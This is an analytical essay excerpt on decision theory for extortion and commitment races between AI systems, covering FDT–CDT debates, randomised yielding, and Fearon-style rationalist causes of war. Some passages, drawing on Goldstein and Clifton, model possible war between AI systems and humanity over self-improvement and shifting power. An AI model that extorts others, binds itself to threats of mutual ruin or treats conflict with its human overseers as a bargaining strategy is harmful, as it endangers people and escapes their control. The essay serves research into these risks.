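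The larger the demand, the less likely the target must be to yield if it is to deter the threat. It can yield to a demand of 10 units with any probability below 6/7, but to a demand of 50 only with a probability below 6/11. In mechanical blackmail, a target could pay 99.8% of the time and still not be worth blackmailing. The blackmailer would gain $998 from the payments on average and lose $2,000 from the refusals. If she went ahead regardless, the target would lose about $3,000 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 it would lose by always refusing.

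At a yield probability of 0.65, the threatener expects to lose only 1.5 units by making its demand, so a slight overestimate of that probability could lead it to go ahead. The target can widen this margin by yielding less often. Each reduction of 0.1 lowers the target's expected payoff if threatened by 3 units and the threatener's by 9. At 0.5, the target would still keep 55 units on average if threatened, and the threatener would expect to lose 15.

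To find the ceiling, the target has to know how much the threatener values the 30 units and how much the threatener would lose in a war. Suppose the target assumes a loss of 60 when the real figure is 10. The true ceiling is then 1/4, and a target that yields with a probability of 0.65 gives the threatener an average profit of 16 units. A threatener that knew about the policy would therefore want to exaggerate how much it would lose in a war.

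A cautious target bases its choice on the smallest loss it thinks the threatener could suffer in a war. If it knows only that this loss would be between 20 and 60 units, it should yield with a probability below 20/(30 + 20), or 0.4, which still leaves it with almost 52 units on average if the threatener makes the threat. If it knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, it can't identify a safe probability of yielding and should refuse.

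The threatener must also be unable to predict the random device's output. If it could, it would make its demand only when the target was going to yield. It would then gain 30 units 65% of the time and never fight, and the target would average 80.5 units instead of 100. A pseudorandom number generator, which computes its output from a starting value, might not be enough against a very good predictor. The target would need a source of true randomness, and the threatener would have to believe that the target was using it.

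### Whether refusing is rational once the threat has come

Academic critics of FDT mostly accept that it can be good to be the kind of agent that refuses, but they deny that this makes refusing rational once the threat has arrived. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes a blackmailer who knows of an indiscretion that would ruin the victim if it became public, and who will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in such a situation again. Schwarz says that the victim should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed, but he considers this irrelevant to someone who is already being blackmailed, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

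He admits that this is a clash of intuitions and that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He then questions the claim that FDT agents do better, because it depends on how one measures success. Among agents facing a blackmailer, those who follow CDT do far better. Over a lifetime, FDT agents may do better because they face fewer blackmailers. But someone might also set out to punish agents for following FDT, and an engineer who expected that would build a different kind of agent.

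Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated the point about punishment. They limit their claim that FDT is superior to what they call fair problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Their blackmailer is fair in this sense because she cares only about whether the target would pay. A causal reasoner that predictably refused would be just as safe from her. They concede that they have no formal definition of fairness, and Schwarz knows of no way to interpret the term that makes FDT always come out ahead without already assuming the theory.

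Schwarz also objects to how FDT evaluates options. It supposes that a mathematical function returns something other than its actual output, but anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. Without a rule for such suppositions, FDT doesn't determine what the blackmailer would have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this gap as their theory's main drawback compared with CDT, but regard it as a technical problem. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproven claims, even though each such claim or its negation is probably a contradiction.

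In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) states the complaint about refusal as a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. An agent that is certain what each option will bring should choose the option with the highest payoff. On this principle, a target that has received the demand and is certain that refusing means war must yield.

In MacAskill's most vivid example, called Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking the left box sets off a bomb that burns the agent to death, and taking the empty right box costs $100. A predictor who died long ago put the bomb there only because she predicted that the agent would take the right box, and she is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions. According to MacAskill, an agent following FDT would take the left box and burn, because agents who would do so almost always find no bomb there.

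Abram Demski, a researcher who works on such decision theories, replied beneath MacAskill's critique that the choice is optimal given the probabilities that define the problem. An agent disposed to take the left box was almost certain to save $100 and was extremely unlucky. If it complains on seeing the bomb, it is like a gambler who took an excellent bet, lost, and now calls the bet irrational.

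In the two-system example, suppose the threatener predicts the target correctly 99% of the time and makes its demand only when it predicts that the target will yield. A refuser then averages 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 40 = 99.4 units, while a yielder averages 0.99 × 70 + 0.01 × 100 = 70.3. But when a refuser receives a demand, it gets 40 units, and yielding would have left it with 70. Both camps can accept these figures. Demski judges the target by its average over all the ways the meeting could have gone, whereas MacAskill judges it by what it can still get after receiving the demand.

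Demski describes this as a disagreement about whether a plan has to be the best one from every later point in the game, as subgame perfection requires. He drops that requirement and asks only which complete plan has the highest expected value at the outset. MacAskill objects that an agent judged this way would ignore what it learns. In his example, someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found they prefer hummus would have to choose avocado. Demski answers that a plan can take new information into account, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "choose avocado" even by the original expectations. Judging from the outset makes a difference only when someone else's earlier behaviour depends on the plan, as a threatener's does.

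In another reply to Schwarz, the LessWrong commenter dxu argued that a blackmailer who predicts people has to consider hypothetical versions of them, so someone who seems to be facing blackmail might be one of those versions. A person who would refuse probably is one, since the blackmailer leaves real refusers alone. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is the real version.

MacAskill would rather keep CDT and apply it to dispositions as well as acts. On this view, which he calls global CDT, yielding is the right act once the threat has been made, but a disposition to refuse can still be the right one to have. Schwarz similarly suggests that anyone designing an agent build a causal reasoner with enough pride or vengefulness to prefer mutual ruin to submission.

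Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory is a poor candidate for the correct account of rational choice if, by its own standards, its followers should stop using it as soon as possible. Some causal decision theorists accept that this is true of their theory and hold that it can be rational to make a plan and later rational to abandon it.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes the debate between the two sides as an impasse and proposes a truce. According to the essay, everyone agrees that an agent should bind itself to refuse blackmail if it can do so before a near-perfect predictor decides whether to blackmail it. An agent could therefore commit now to acting, in every situation, as it would have wanted to bind itself to act. It would then behave like an FDT agent, and causal theorists could still call its later refusals irrational.

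Whether refusal is rational hardly matters to the two systems, because the threatener needs to know only what the target will do. Threatening a target is equally unprofitable whether it refuses out of pride, because of a prior commitment or because it follows FDT. Prior commitment and FDT can still lead to different outcomes in cases like Retro Blackmail, where the prediction rests on code older than the commitment. *Reframing* argues that this difference hardly affects humans, and probably few other agents, because nobody was predicting them closely enough before they committed.

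## Why the threatener may commit first

A policy of refusal protects the target only from threateners that take that policy into account. A threatener could instead commit to making its demand, and to fighting if refused, without first finding out how the target decides. Refusing would then lead to war instead of preventing the threat.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this possibility pushes agents to bind themselves as early as they can. In a commitment race, each side gains by binding itself before it learns what the other has bound itself to. Kokotajlo had in mind consequentialists, agents that choose purely by expected consequences and do not care how their options came about. He calls them "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and "cowards" because they adapt to whatever incentives others have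 set up, even by bad behaviour. A causal reasoner that meets a threatener only once fits this description.

Whichever of two such agents commits first can largely dictate what the other does. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. If both throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

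### The commitment game

Suppose each system in the two-system example must decide whether to bind itself before learning anything about the other's choice. A threatener that binds itself will make its demand and fight if refused. An unbound threatener would back down, and the target knows this. A target that binds itself refuses every demand, while an unbound target yields if refusing would mean war. The table gives the threatener's holdings first.

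| | Target binds itself | Target stays unbound |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener binds itself | 40 and 40 | 130 and 70 |
| Threatener stays unbound | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |

If the threatener has bound itself, the target gets 40 units by binding itself too and 70 by staying unbound. If the threatener has not, the target gets 100 either way. Binding itself is therefore weakly dominated for the target, meaning that it never helps and sometimes leaves the target 30 units worse off. Staying unbound is the better choice if there is even a slight chance that the threatener has bound itself. A threatener that follows this reasoning will expect an unbound target and bind itself.

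Refusal protected the target in mechanical blackmail only because the blackmailer predicted the refusal before deciding what to do. If the threatener in this game first checks whether the target has bound itself, and binds itself only if the target has not, a bound target keeps 100 units and an unbound one keeps 70.

There are also cases in between. Let s be the chance that the threatener looks first, and suppose that it otherwise binds itself blindly. A target that binds itself then expects

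100s + 40(1 − s),

which is more than 70 if s is above 1/2. So the target should bind itself only if its choice is likely enough to reach the threatener in time to change what the threatener does. Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) generally assume that it will. Kokotajlo's argument implies that the threatener has a reason to make sure it doesn't.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar contest in 1984. Two people share a desert island, and each can read the other's intentions. One becomes someone who always carries out his threats, then threatens to destroy the island with a bomb unless the other works for him. The worker can free himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, since threatening him would then be pointless. But Parfit points out that this works only because the bomber has foolishly failed to threaten that he would ignore any such change. If he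 had, the worker would have had to choose between working for him and being blown up.

### What "first" means

In a commitment race, an agent moves first if it settles its policy without knowing the other's, and the other learns of that policy before settling its own. Clock time does not determine who is first. According to Kokotajlo, each agent learns about the other along its own timeline, and at any point a consequentialist gives in to the commitments it has learned of so far.

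The younger of two systems can therefore commit first. Suppose a target has existed for a million years without settling how it would respond to threats. It now works out that a certain kind of system, which nobody has built yet, would bind itself to extort the target. If the target decides to give in when such a system appears, the extortion has worked before the threatener exists.

This makes it risky to learn about an opponent. Kokotajlo noted in the comments on his post that more knowledge does not always mean more power. A threatener that knows nothing about its target can commit to "my demand or war", leaving a target that knows all about the threatener to decide whether to go along. Both sides therefore have a reason to settle their policies before thinking much about each other, when they least understand how a commitment could go wrong.

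One objection is that a capable system would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that a system may commit before it is that capable. He expects agents to weigh the advantages of committing early against those of thinking longer, but still to commit sooner than is good for them collectively, because each gains individually from being early.

One commenter suggested that an agent could refuse to look at what the other side does. If a driver in a game of Chicken wears a blindfold, the other driver gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo answered that wearing a blindfold is also a sort of commitment, because the driver has decided to act on earlier beliefs, hoping that the other driver will notice. A target that refuses to read messages or study the threatener is in the same position. If the threatener notices this refusal before binding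 itself, the target is safe. Otherwise, the two may end up in a war over a demand that the target never read.

Threats of mutual ruin are fairly rare among people, but Kokotajlo does not find this very reassuring, partly because software can bind itself more easily than people can. A friend of his, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he imagines how badly this could have gone if she had been able to commit to it. AI systems might also make their commitments believable more easily, and they may have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. He adds that people do make brutal threats and fight costly wars, especially under anarchy. By September 2020 he considered commitment races one of the most important things to think about, though he was not certain they would be a big problem.

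### Policies chosen in advance

An updateless agent seems to have no need to hurry, because it can work out the best advance policy after a threat arrives and still follow it. Yudkowsky made this point in reply to Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), arguing that updatelessness is what keeps information from harming an agent. He held that a rational agent should never have to avoid learning something, unless another agent punishes it for having learned it and is itself worse off for doing so.

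Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn whatever they like, but argued that they must decide in advance which of their actions will depend on what they learn. An agent that lets its actions depend on the other side's policy can respond well to that policy, but the other side may be able to exploit this. In his view, any rule for deciding how much dependence to allow must rely on the agent's prior, the beliefs it starts from. An agent that expects others to simulate it and adapt to what they find has reason to be aggressive. Two agents with different priors may each choose the policy that looks best to them and end up at war.

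The two-system example can show which priors would favour aggression. Suppose an updateless threatener has to choose a policy before it knows what kind of target it will meet. It can be selective, threatening only targets that would yield to it, or stubborn, threatening every target and fighting after every refusal. Some targets yield to anyone, some refuse everyone, and others adapt. Adaptive targets refuse selective threateners, because refusing deters them, but yield to stubborn ones, because nothing deters them.

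| Target | Selective threatener holds | Stubborn threatener holds |
|---|---|---|
| Yields to anyone | 130 | 130 |
| Refuses everyone | 100 | 40 |
| Adapts | 100 | 130 |

A stubborn threatener does 60 units worse than a selective one against each target that refuses everyone, and 30 units better against each target that adapts. Stubbornness is therefore better if the threatener expects more than two adaptive targets for every firm refuser. If the threatener lost only 10 units in a war, the threshold would fall to one adaptive target for every three firm refusers. A threatener that reasons this way knowingly accepts the risk of war in exchange for what the adaptive targets will concede.

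DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that updateless policies and conditional commitments can stop an agent from overlooking basic contingencies, but do not remove its incentive to limit how much its decisions depend on the other side's. In extortion, both sides have this incentive. The target wants to commit to refusing so that the threatener adapts by leaving it alone, and the threatener wants to commit to fighting so that the target adapts by giving in. If this is a good reason for the target to ignore the threatener's policy, it is also a reason for the threatener to ignore the target's.

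The payoffs break this symmetry somewhat in the target's favour. Committing blindly benefits the threatener only if the target is more than 2/3 likely to give way, while committing to refuse benefits the target if the threatener is more than 1/2 likely to give way. DiGiovanni expects capable agents to mostly avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only that several common arguments for this are unconvincing and overconfident.

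A reader of Soto's post suggested a compromise in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but takes account of whatever it works out by reasoning. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto replied that he would adopt this rule too if he were sure that everyone else would. But another agent might see an advantage in exploiting those who did, and might commit early because of unusual beliefs.

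### A population of threateners

How much a target should worry about stubborn threateners depends on how common they are. Let r be the share of threateners that are stubborn, meaning that they make their demand whatever the target's policy is. The rest are selective and make it only if they expect to gain from it. The target meets one threatener and cannot tell which kind it is. Assume that selective threateners predict the target's policy correctly, that every threatener fights after a refusal, and that r stays the same whatever the target does.

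A target that always refuses hears only from the stubborn threateners, and loses 60 units to each, so its expected loss is 60r. A target that always yields hears from both kinds and loses 30. A target that yields with a probability of 0.65 is just below the 2/3 that selective threateners need, so they leave it alone. Each stubborn threatener costs it

0.65 × 30 + 0.35 × 60 = 40.5 units

on average, which makes its expected loss 40.5r.

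| Share of stubborn threateners (r) | Always refuse | Yield with probability 0.65 | Always yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 8.1 | 30 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 16.2 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 24.3 | 30 |
| 0.8 | 48 | 32.4 | 30 |

Always refusing is better than always yielding when r is below 1/2. Yielding with a probability of 0.65 is better than always refusing if there are any stubborn threateners, and it is better than always yielding until r reaches 30/40.5, or about 0.74. A yield probability just under 2/3 would lower the expected loss to about 40r. When r is above 3/4, any yield probability low enough to deter the selective threateners causes more loss through war than it prevents, so the target does best to yield every time.

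The least safe of these assumptions is that r stays fixed. A threatener deciding whether to be stubborn will consider how targets are likely to respond. It loses 60 units against a target that always refuses, but only 1.5 on average against one that yields with probability 0.65. The 0.65 policy reduces a single target's expected loss but does little to discourage stubbornness. If most targets adopted it, r might well be higher than if most always refused. With a yield probability of 0.4, a stubborn threatener would lose 24 units on average, and the target's expected loss would be 48r.

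Kokotajlo argued that threateners have a strong incentive to commit to exploitative policies if they are confident of meeting consequentialists. If they expect many targets to have defences against exploitation, they have an incentive not to commit, because they would waste resources on fights and might provoke others into joining forces against them. So r should be high if threateners tend to commit early, before they know much about targets, or if they have little to lose in a war. It should be low if they expect refusals and would lose a lot in a war. Nobody can estimate r for systems that don't exist, so these figures show only how the best policy changes with r.

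### Whether capable agents would race

Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that commitment races happen only between agents that "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed. Under his rule for the Ultimatum game, an agent responds to an unfair demand the same way no matter how early the other player committed to it, so that player gains nothing by committing early. He was also suspicious of any theory in which the first player to commit gets $9 of the $10, especially if that player has less computing power.

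Kokotajlo agreed with most of this. He had limited his argument to consequentialists, and by his definition an agent that reasons like Yudkowsky is not one. He was concerned about the AI systems that people will actually build. If experts were asked today for an account of rationality, they would probably offer causal or evidential decision theory (CDT or EDT) or standard game theory, which are all consequentialist in his sense. A system might adopt one of these from its designers or early surroundings. By the time it could rewrite itself into something better, it might already be caught in a race.

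Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and others seemed to have got stuck at about the same place. Dai did not know how to generalise what Yudkowsky said he would do in one particular game into a decision theory, even informally. He found it just as plausible that everyone would try to win the races by being as clever as possible, or that they would end up with a messy mixture of racing and trading. Yudkowsky then conceded that there was a basic structural problem he did not know how to solve. He had meant to describe properties a solution should have, and did not claim to have derived one.

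Soto also doubted that randomised refusal would solve the problem. A player that refuses often enough to make unfair demands unprofitable is counting on the other player to adapt. But the other player could make a similar move by punishing anyone whose idea of a fair share is too far from its own. Which of them should then adapt depends, again, on the beliefs they started with.

Kokotajlo accepted that there might be no simple decision rule that works well when many different agents are learning about each other and making commitments, and that the messy minds of many existing people might do better. He suggested an agent that mostly maximises expected value but never does anything that a built-in test classifies as letting itself be exploited. It could put off thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it had worked out better principles of bargaining. It could also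 learn from history, since human cultures have developed ideas of fairness that let people with different interests cooperate without rewarding exploiters. He thought that few agents start out as pure consequentialists, and that any that do have a reason to change if they understand commitment races.

Another commenter objected that such a test stops exploitation only if would-be exploiters respond to it. They might decide that softening their demands would weaken their bargaining position, and adopt their own principle against it. Kokotajlo answered that an agent that never gives in to threats can't be exploited by them, because exploitation means that the exploiter benefits. He admitted that others might still do nasty things to it. In the two-system example, a target that never gives in can still end up with 40 units, although the threatener gets no more.

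Dai was also sceptical about learning from people, because he thought they were bad at resisting threats. Governments quite often negotiate with terrorists, for example, and AI systems that learned from humans or deferred to them might be no better. Kokotajlo replied that society mostly functions anyway. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is not a major problem, because governments suppress it. He expected AI systems to be much better than people at cooperating, but still treated commitment races as one of his top priorities. The kidnapping example offers little reassurance in the two-civilisation scenario, where the target has no government to turn to.

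### Committing without looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) claims that the time pressure is an illusion. The post considers two artificial superintelligences (ASIs) at opposite ends of the universe that bargain by simulating each other. Each has to commit before it simulates the other and sees the other's commitment, but it must not think for so long that the other can no longer simulate it. Neither deadline is urgent, so both can think carefully about what to demand, provided that neither looks at the other's commitment first.

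Two blind commitments can still clash, and the post proposes to limit the damage by making punishment proportional. Suppose each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49%, plus a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each side at first takes 50% and loses one point to the other's punishment. Both are now further below their target, so they destroy a little more, and so on. The final share x satisfies

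x = 49 − 0.5(51 − x),

which gives x = 47. The clash has destroyed 6% of the pie instead of all of it. The same rule becomes expensive if the demands are further apart. If each side demanded 60% and allowed the other 40%, they would end up with 20% each.

Two sides dividing a pie might both guess an even split without knowing each other's choice. In the two-system example, however, each side already holds 100 units, so the target might consider any demand excessive. War in that example is also all or nothing, so the proposal would help only if the threatener had committed to a milder punishment that increased the further the target's offer fell short of the demand.

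Soto questions the idea that superintelligences will avoid conflict because they are so capable. Beating a human at Go gets easier as a system improves, because the difficulty of the task is fixed, but beating a copy of itself doesn't, because the copy improves too. He thinks avoiding conflict is more like playing a copy, since more intelligent agents can find better ways to coordinate but also better ways to trick each other to get a slightly larger share. Coordination might improve faster than trickery, but that is a further assumption.

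The 2025 post's solution has a "potentially fatal flaw", its author reported three days after telling readers he was 75% confident in it. He had compared an agent that can't be moved from its demand to a rock with an ultimatum. A target that refuses all such agents could do better by making an exception, and yielding to any agent that bound itself to its demand before it could have known about the exception. This would save the target from some wars, and it could not encourage anyone to make such a commitment, since it excludes agents who were influenced by it. But then an agent that commits without thinking about how others will respond may win after all, which restarts the race to commit first.

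With the population figures above, a target that could recognise such threateners would lose 30r by paying them, compared with 60r if it refused everyone. It would also be one of the adaptive targets that make stubbornness profitable.

A commenter on the post argued that the target's refusal is aimed at the earlier decision to become a rock, even though only the rock is left to receive it. If most rocks were once unfair agents that hid their origins, targets would learn to suspect and refuse every rock, and becoming a rock would stop working. The post's author came to think that this might be a better account than his own, though he was less certain than before that races end fairly. The account requires refusals to influence agents that may be much simpler than the target and unable to simulate it. He first thought this impossible, but then suggested that even a complex mind may make its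 decisions using simpler algorithms, some of which a simpler agent could imagine and take into account.

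## Why capable systems might settle and not fight

In the two-system example, a commitment race can end in a war that leaves each system with 40 units, when many deals would have given both more. Fearon (1995) raised the same puzzle about states in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He argued that because fighting destroys part of what the two sides want, there is always some division that both would prefer to war. Anyone who explains a war between rational states therefore has to explain why they didn't agree on such a division.

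### The range of deals

In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100 in any way they both accept. They can also go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each player, and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

More generally, let the stakes be 1, let w be the chance that side A would win, and let a and b be what war would cost A and B as shares of the stakes. A expects w − a from war, and B expects 1 − w − b. A peaceful division that gives A a share x is better for both if

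w − a < x < w + b.

This range is a + b wide, so it exists whenever war harms either side and grows as war becomes more destructive. Fearon assumes that each side has a true chance of winning, even if nobody knows it, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the sides can divide the stakes as finely as they wish.

In the two-system example, there are 200 units to divide, and war leaves each side with 40. Both sides prefer any division that gives each more than 40 to war, so the threatener could hold anything between 40 and 160. This range includes both the original division of 100 each and the division that results if the target yields, with 130 for the threatener and 70 for the target.

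Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to commit to a deal. He finds a third reason, that the stakes can't be divided, less convincing. *War Is in the Error Term* replies that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance.

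### Strength that is hard to show

In Fearon's model of private information, one side makes a demand without knowing how much war would harm the other. A larger demand gains more if the other side accepts it but is more likely to lead to war.

Suppose the threatener knows only that the target would lose between 20 and 100 units in a war, with every figure equally likely, and that the target yields if the demand is smaller than that loss. If the threatener would lose 60 units in a war, it does best to demand 20, which the target will always accept. If it would lose only 10, it does best to demand 45 and accept a 31% chance of war. So uncertainty about the target is most likely to lead to war when the threatener would lose little by fighting.

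The target would claim that war would do it little harm whether or not that was true, so asking it wouldn't help. In Fearon's model, costless announcements generally change neither the demand nor the risk of war. A costly signal can be informative if a less determined side would not dare to send it. But the obvious signals of this kind, such as mobilising troops, make war more likely.

Some strengths can also lose their value once the other side has seen them. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but explaining its plan of attack to the Russians would have made the plan less likely to work. An AI system would have the same difficulty if its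 best weapon exploited a flaw that its rival had not discovered.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AI systems of roughly human-level power. He expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and the inner workings of AI systems are hard to interpret. The two sides may also analyse the same evidence differently, and people who think of AI as a docile tool may not take it seriously as an opponent.

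Two systems from separate civilisations would have no earlier wars to learn from either, and might know even less about each other's weapons. They would probably not underestimate machines as humans tend to. Differences in how they analyse evidence might also matter less, since Fearon holds that fully rational agents with the same information reach the same estimate.

Disagreement about who would win is not enough to cause war in the two-system example. War leaves only 80 of the 200 units, so even a system certain of winning all 80 would prefer an even split, which gives it 100. For no peaceful division to satisfy both systems, their expected gains from war would have to total more than 200 units. At least one system would then have to believe that war would leave more than 100 units, not the 80 in the example.

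AI systems may be able to reveal information in ways that states cannot. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* (part of a 2022 series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni), Clifton suggests that each system could make a copy of itself, let the copies inspect each other, and have them report back only what the two sides need to reach a bargain. A system could also offer to reveal its strength and a secret weapon if the other side promises not to exploit the secret. They could then settle by a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning it would have had in a war.

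Sometimes the ability to prove their strength is enough to make systems reveal it. The strongest have a reason to reveal theirs, which makes silence look like weakness, so the next strongest reveal theirs too, and so on. This may not happen if a system can't reveal its strength without also exposing a vulnerability. Clifton adds that a complex civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many factors that others could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations. Strangers would also need a way to check that the copy or the evidence was genuine.

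### Deals that nobody enforces

Even two systems that knew everything about each other might not trust each other to keep a deal. Fearon thinks the absence of any authority above states, which people often blame for war, causes war between rational states only in particular situations.

A large advantage to striking first can prevent a settlement. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In his $100 game, suppose that whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $75 minus the $20 cost of fighting, or $55. Each player would need at least that much to keep the peace, which would take $110 when there is only $100 to divide. In the two-system example, no attacker could gain more than 80 units from the war as described, so a first strike would prevent a settlement only if it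 could disable the other side's weapons before they did much damage.

Shifting power can also lead to war. Suppose that war today would leave each system with 40 units, but one system is growing and will later be able to take everything with little loss. The growing system would willingly promise to let the other always keep 50 units. But once it was strong enough, it would have no reason to keep that promise, so the declining system might attack now to secure 40. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

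Goldstein gives three reasons to expect such shifts between AI and humanity. AI systems improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and they may learn to improve themselves. Sudden jumps are especially dangerous because rational sides may be able to keep adjusting a bargain when power changes gradually. Two AI systems could both improve in these ways, and distance would make the changes harder to follow. If a message took 1,000 years to arrive, the receiver would learn how strong the sender had been 1,000 years earlier. Two very old systems might have less to fear from sudden growth if both had already reached the limits of technology.

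A declining side that could commit itself to fight rather than accept harsher terms would have less reason to attack early because, as Fearon points out, its bargaining power would not fall as its rival grew. A policy of refusing extortion might therefore prevent some wars, if the growing system believed that its rival would stick to it. The growing system could also reduce its rival's reason to attack by giving up some of its new strength. For a similar reason, European powers that gained territory were sometimes expected to let their rivals make compensating gains.

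A concession can shift the balance of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because the Finns believed Stalin would use the advantage to press for more, and war followed. In the two-system example, a target that hands over 30 units leaves the threatener with 130 and itself with 70. If the threatener can turn resources into weapons, its next demand will be harder to resist. A target that expects repeated demands to leave it with fewer than 40 units would do better to fight over the first one.

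Indivisible stakes are a less likely cause of war between such systems, which can presumably divide energy and matter. When a prize can't be split, the sides can take turns, compensate the loser or draw lots. Fearon's examples include Mafia bosses who used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But the loser of a lottery could still start a war, so Powell (2006) treats indivisibility as a commitment problem and not as a separate cause.

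Goldstein's example of a dispute with no obvious compromise is whether AI systems should be allowed to improve themselves. Permitting even limited improvement would allow a limited shift in power. A demand that a rival system disarm would raise the same difficulty.

AI systems might solve some of these problems by building the treaty into a machine. Clifton suggests that two systems could create a successor whose goal is to carry out their agreement, much like the "values handshake" in Alexander's story. Both would have to inspect the successor and give it control of enough resources to enforce the treaty. If building it took a long time, a system might fall dangerously far behind while it cooperated.

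### Limits on the fighting

A war need not be total if both sides can recognise the same limits. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side does best by doing what it expects the other to do, so both need a focal point, an option that stands out to them without discussion. Schelling's examples include coastlines and the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons.

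Goldstein thinks humans and AI systems would lack many of these focal points. AI systems might have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare in return for the sparing of their own, and without such parallels it is hard to say what responding in kind would mean. Two AI systems that each control the region around a star would have more in common. Both would have territory and machinery to protect, and the empty space between stars might make an obvious boundary. But they would have no history of respecting such limits.

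Limiting the war would also restrict extortion. If fighting cost each side only 20 units, the target would rather fight than hand over 30.

### A simulation of civilisations that cannot talk

*Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024) simulates civilisations that cannot bargain. In a Hobbesian trap, one side attacks because it fears that the other will attack later.

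Each civilisation has a technology level that determines how far it can see and strike. This level grows slowly at first, then quickly, and then plateaus. At each step, one randomly chosen civilisation attacks, hides its technology or does nothing. An attack destroys any weaker civilisation within range and fails against a stronger one. A civilisation loses 1 point if it is destroyed and a smaller amount if it attacks. The penalty for attacking mainly represents moral reluctance.

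The civilisations differ in how they reason about each other. At level 1, a civilisation assumes that the other acts at random, and at level 2, it assumes that the other reasons at level 1. All the experiments involved two civilisations, and in the most informative ones, the stronger believed that the weaker might soon overtake it. The table shows how often the stronger one chose to attack.

| Reasoning level of the stronger civilisation | Its cost of attacking | What it believes attacking costs the other | How often it attacks |
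|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Not considered | Always |
| 1 | 0.1 | Not considered | More often the surer it is that the other will overtake it |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Always |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Never |
| 2 | 0.1 | An even chance of 0 or 0.1 | Up to about 23% of the time |

When attacking carried a penalty of 0.1, a level 1 civilisation feared a rival that might strike at random. A level 2 civilisation realised that an equally reluctant rival would gain nothing by attacking a civilisation it had already overtaken. Attacks returned only when the stronger civilisation thought its rival might not be reluctant. Uncertainty about intentions also made the weaker civilisation hide between 30% and 50% of the time, whereas it almost never hid when both knew that attacking carried a penalty.

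Reasoning about the other side eliminated attacks when each civilisation knew how reluctant the other was, so it did not by itself make attacks more likely, despite the paper's title. The 23% figure is also uncertain, with a confidence interval of almost 25 percentage points either way, although Kuusela and Roy regard the difference from zero attacks as meaningful.

The simulation is a poor guide to threats of mutual ruin. In it, a stronger attacker wins completely and suffers no damage, whereas each side loses 60 units in a war in the two-system example. The civilisations also can't make demands, offers or promises, and attacks arrive instantly. Kuusela and Roy cite an earlier study by Korhonen, who expected long travel times to deter attacks because the target might have become stronger than the attacker by the time the attack arrived. Survivors might also take revenge, and other civilisations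 might notice.

### Causes that survive high capability

Clifton's taxonomy of costly conflict between rational agents builds on Fearon's. Besides private information and the inability to commit to peace, it includes miscoordination, where the agents could have avoided conflict but failed to settle on the same peaceful outcome. Clifton believes these three causes explain all such conflict, apart from a few implausible cases.

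Greater capability should help with the first two, but Clifton gives reasons it might not help soon enough. AI systems may become able to start destructive wars before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. Even once they can do these things, competition may leave them no time. Two systems that meet long after their early development may have passed this stage, though commitments they made during it could still bind them.

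Incompatible commitments, such as those made in a commitment race, are harder to eliminate, even when two systems can prove to each other what they have committed to. Clifton suggests adding backup commitments, so that if two demands conflict, the systems turn to a further bargaining procedure, and to another if that fails. This would help only if both sides had prepared compatible procedures.

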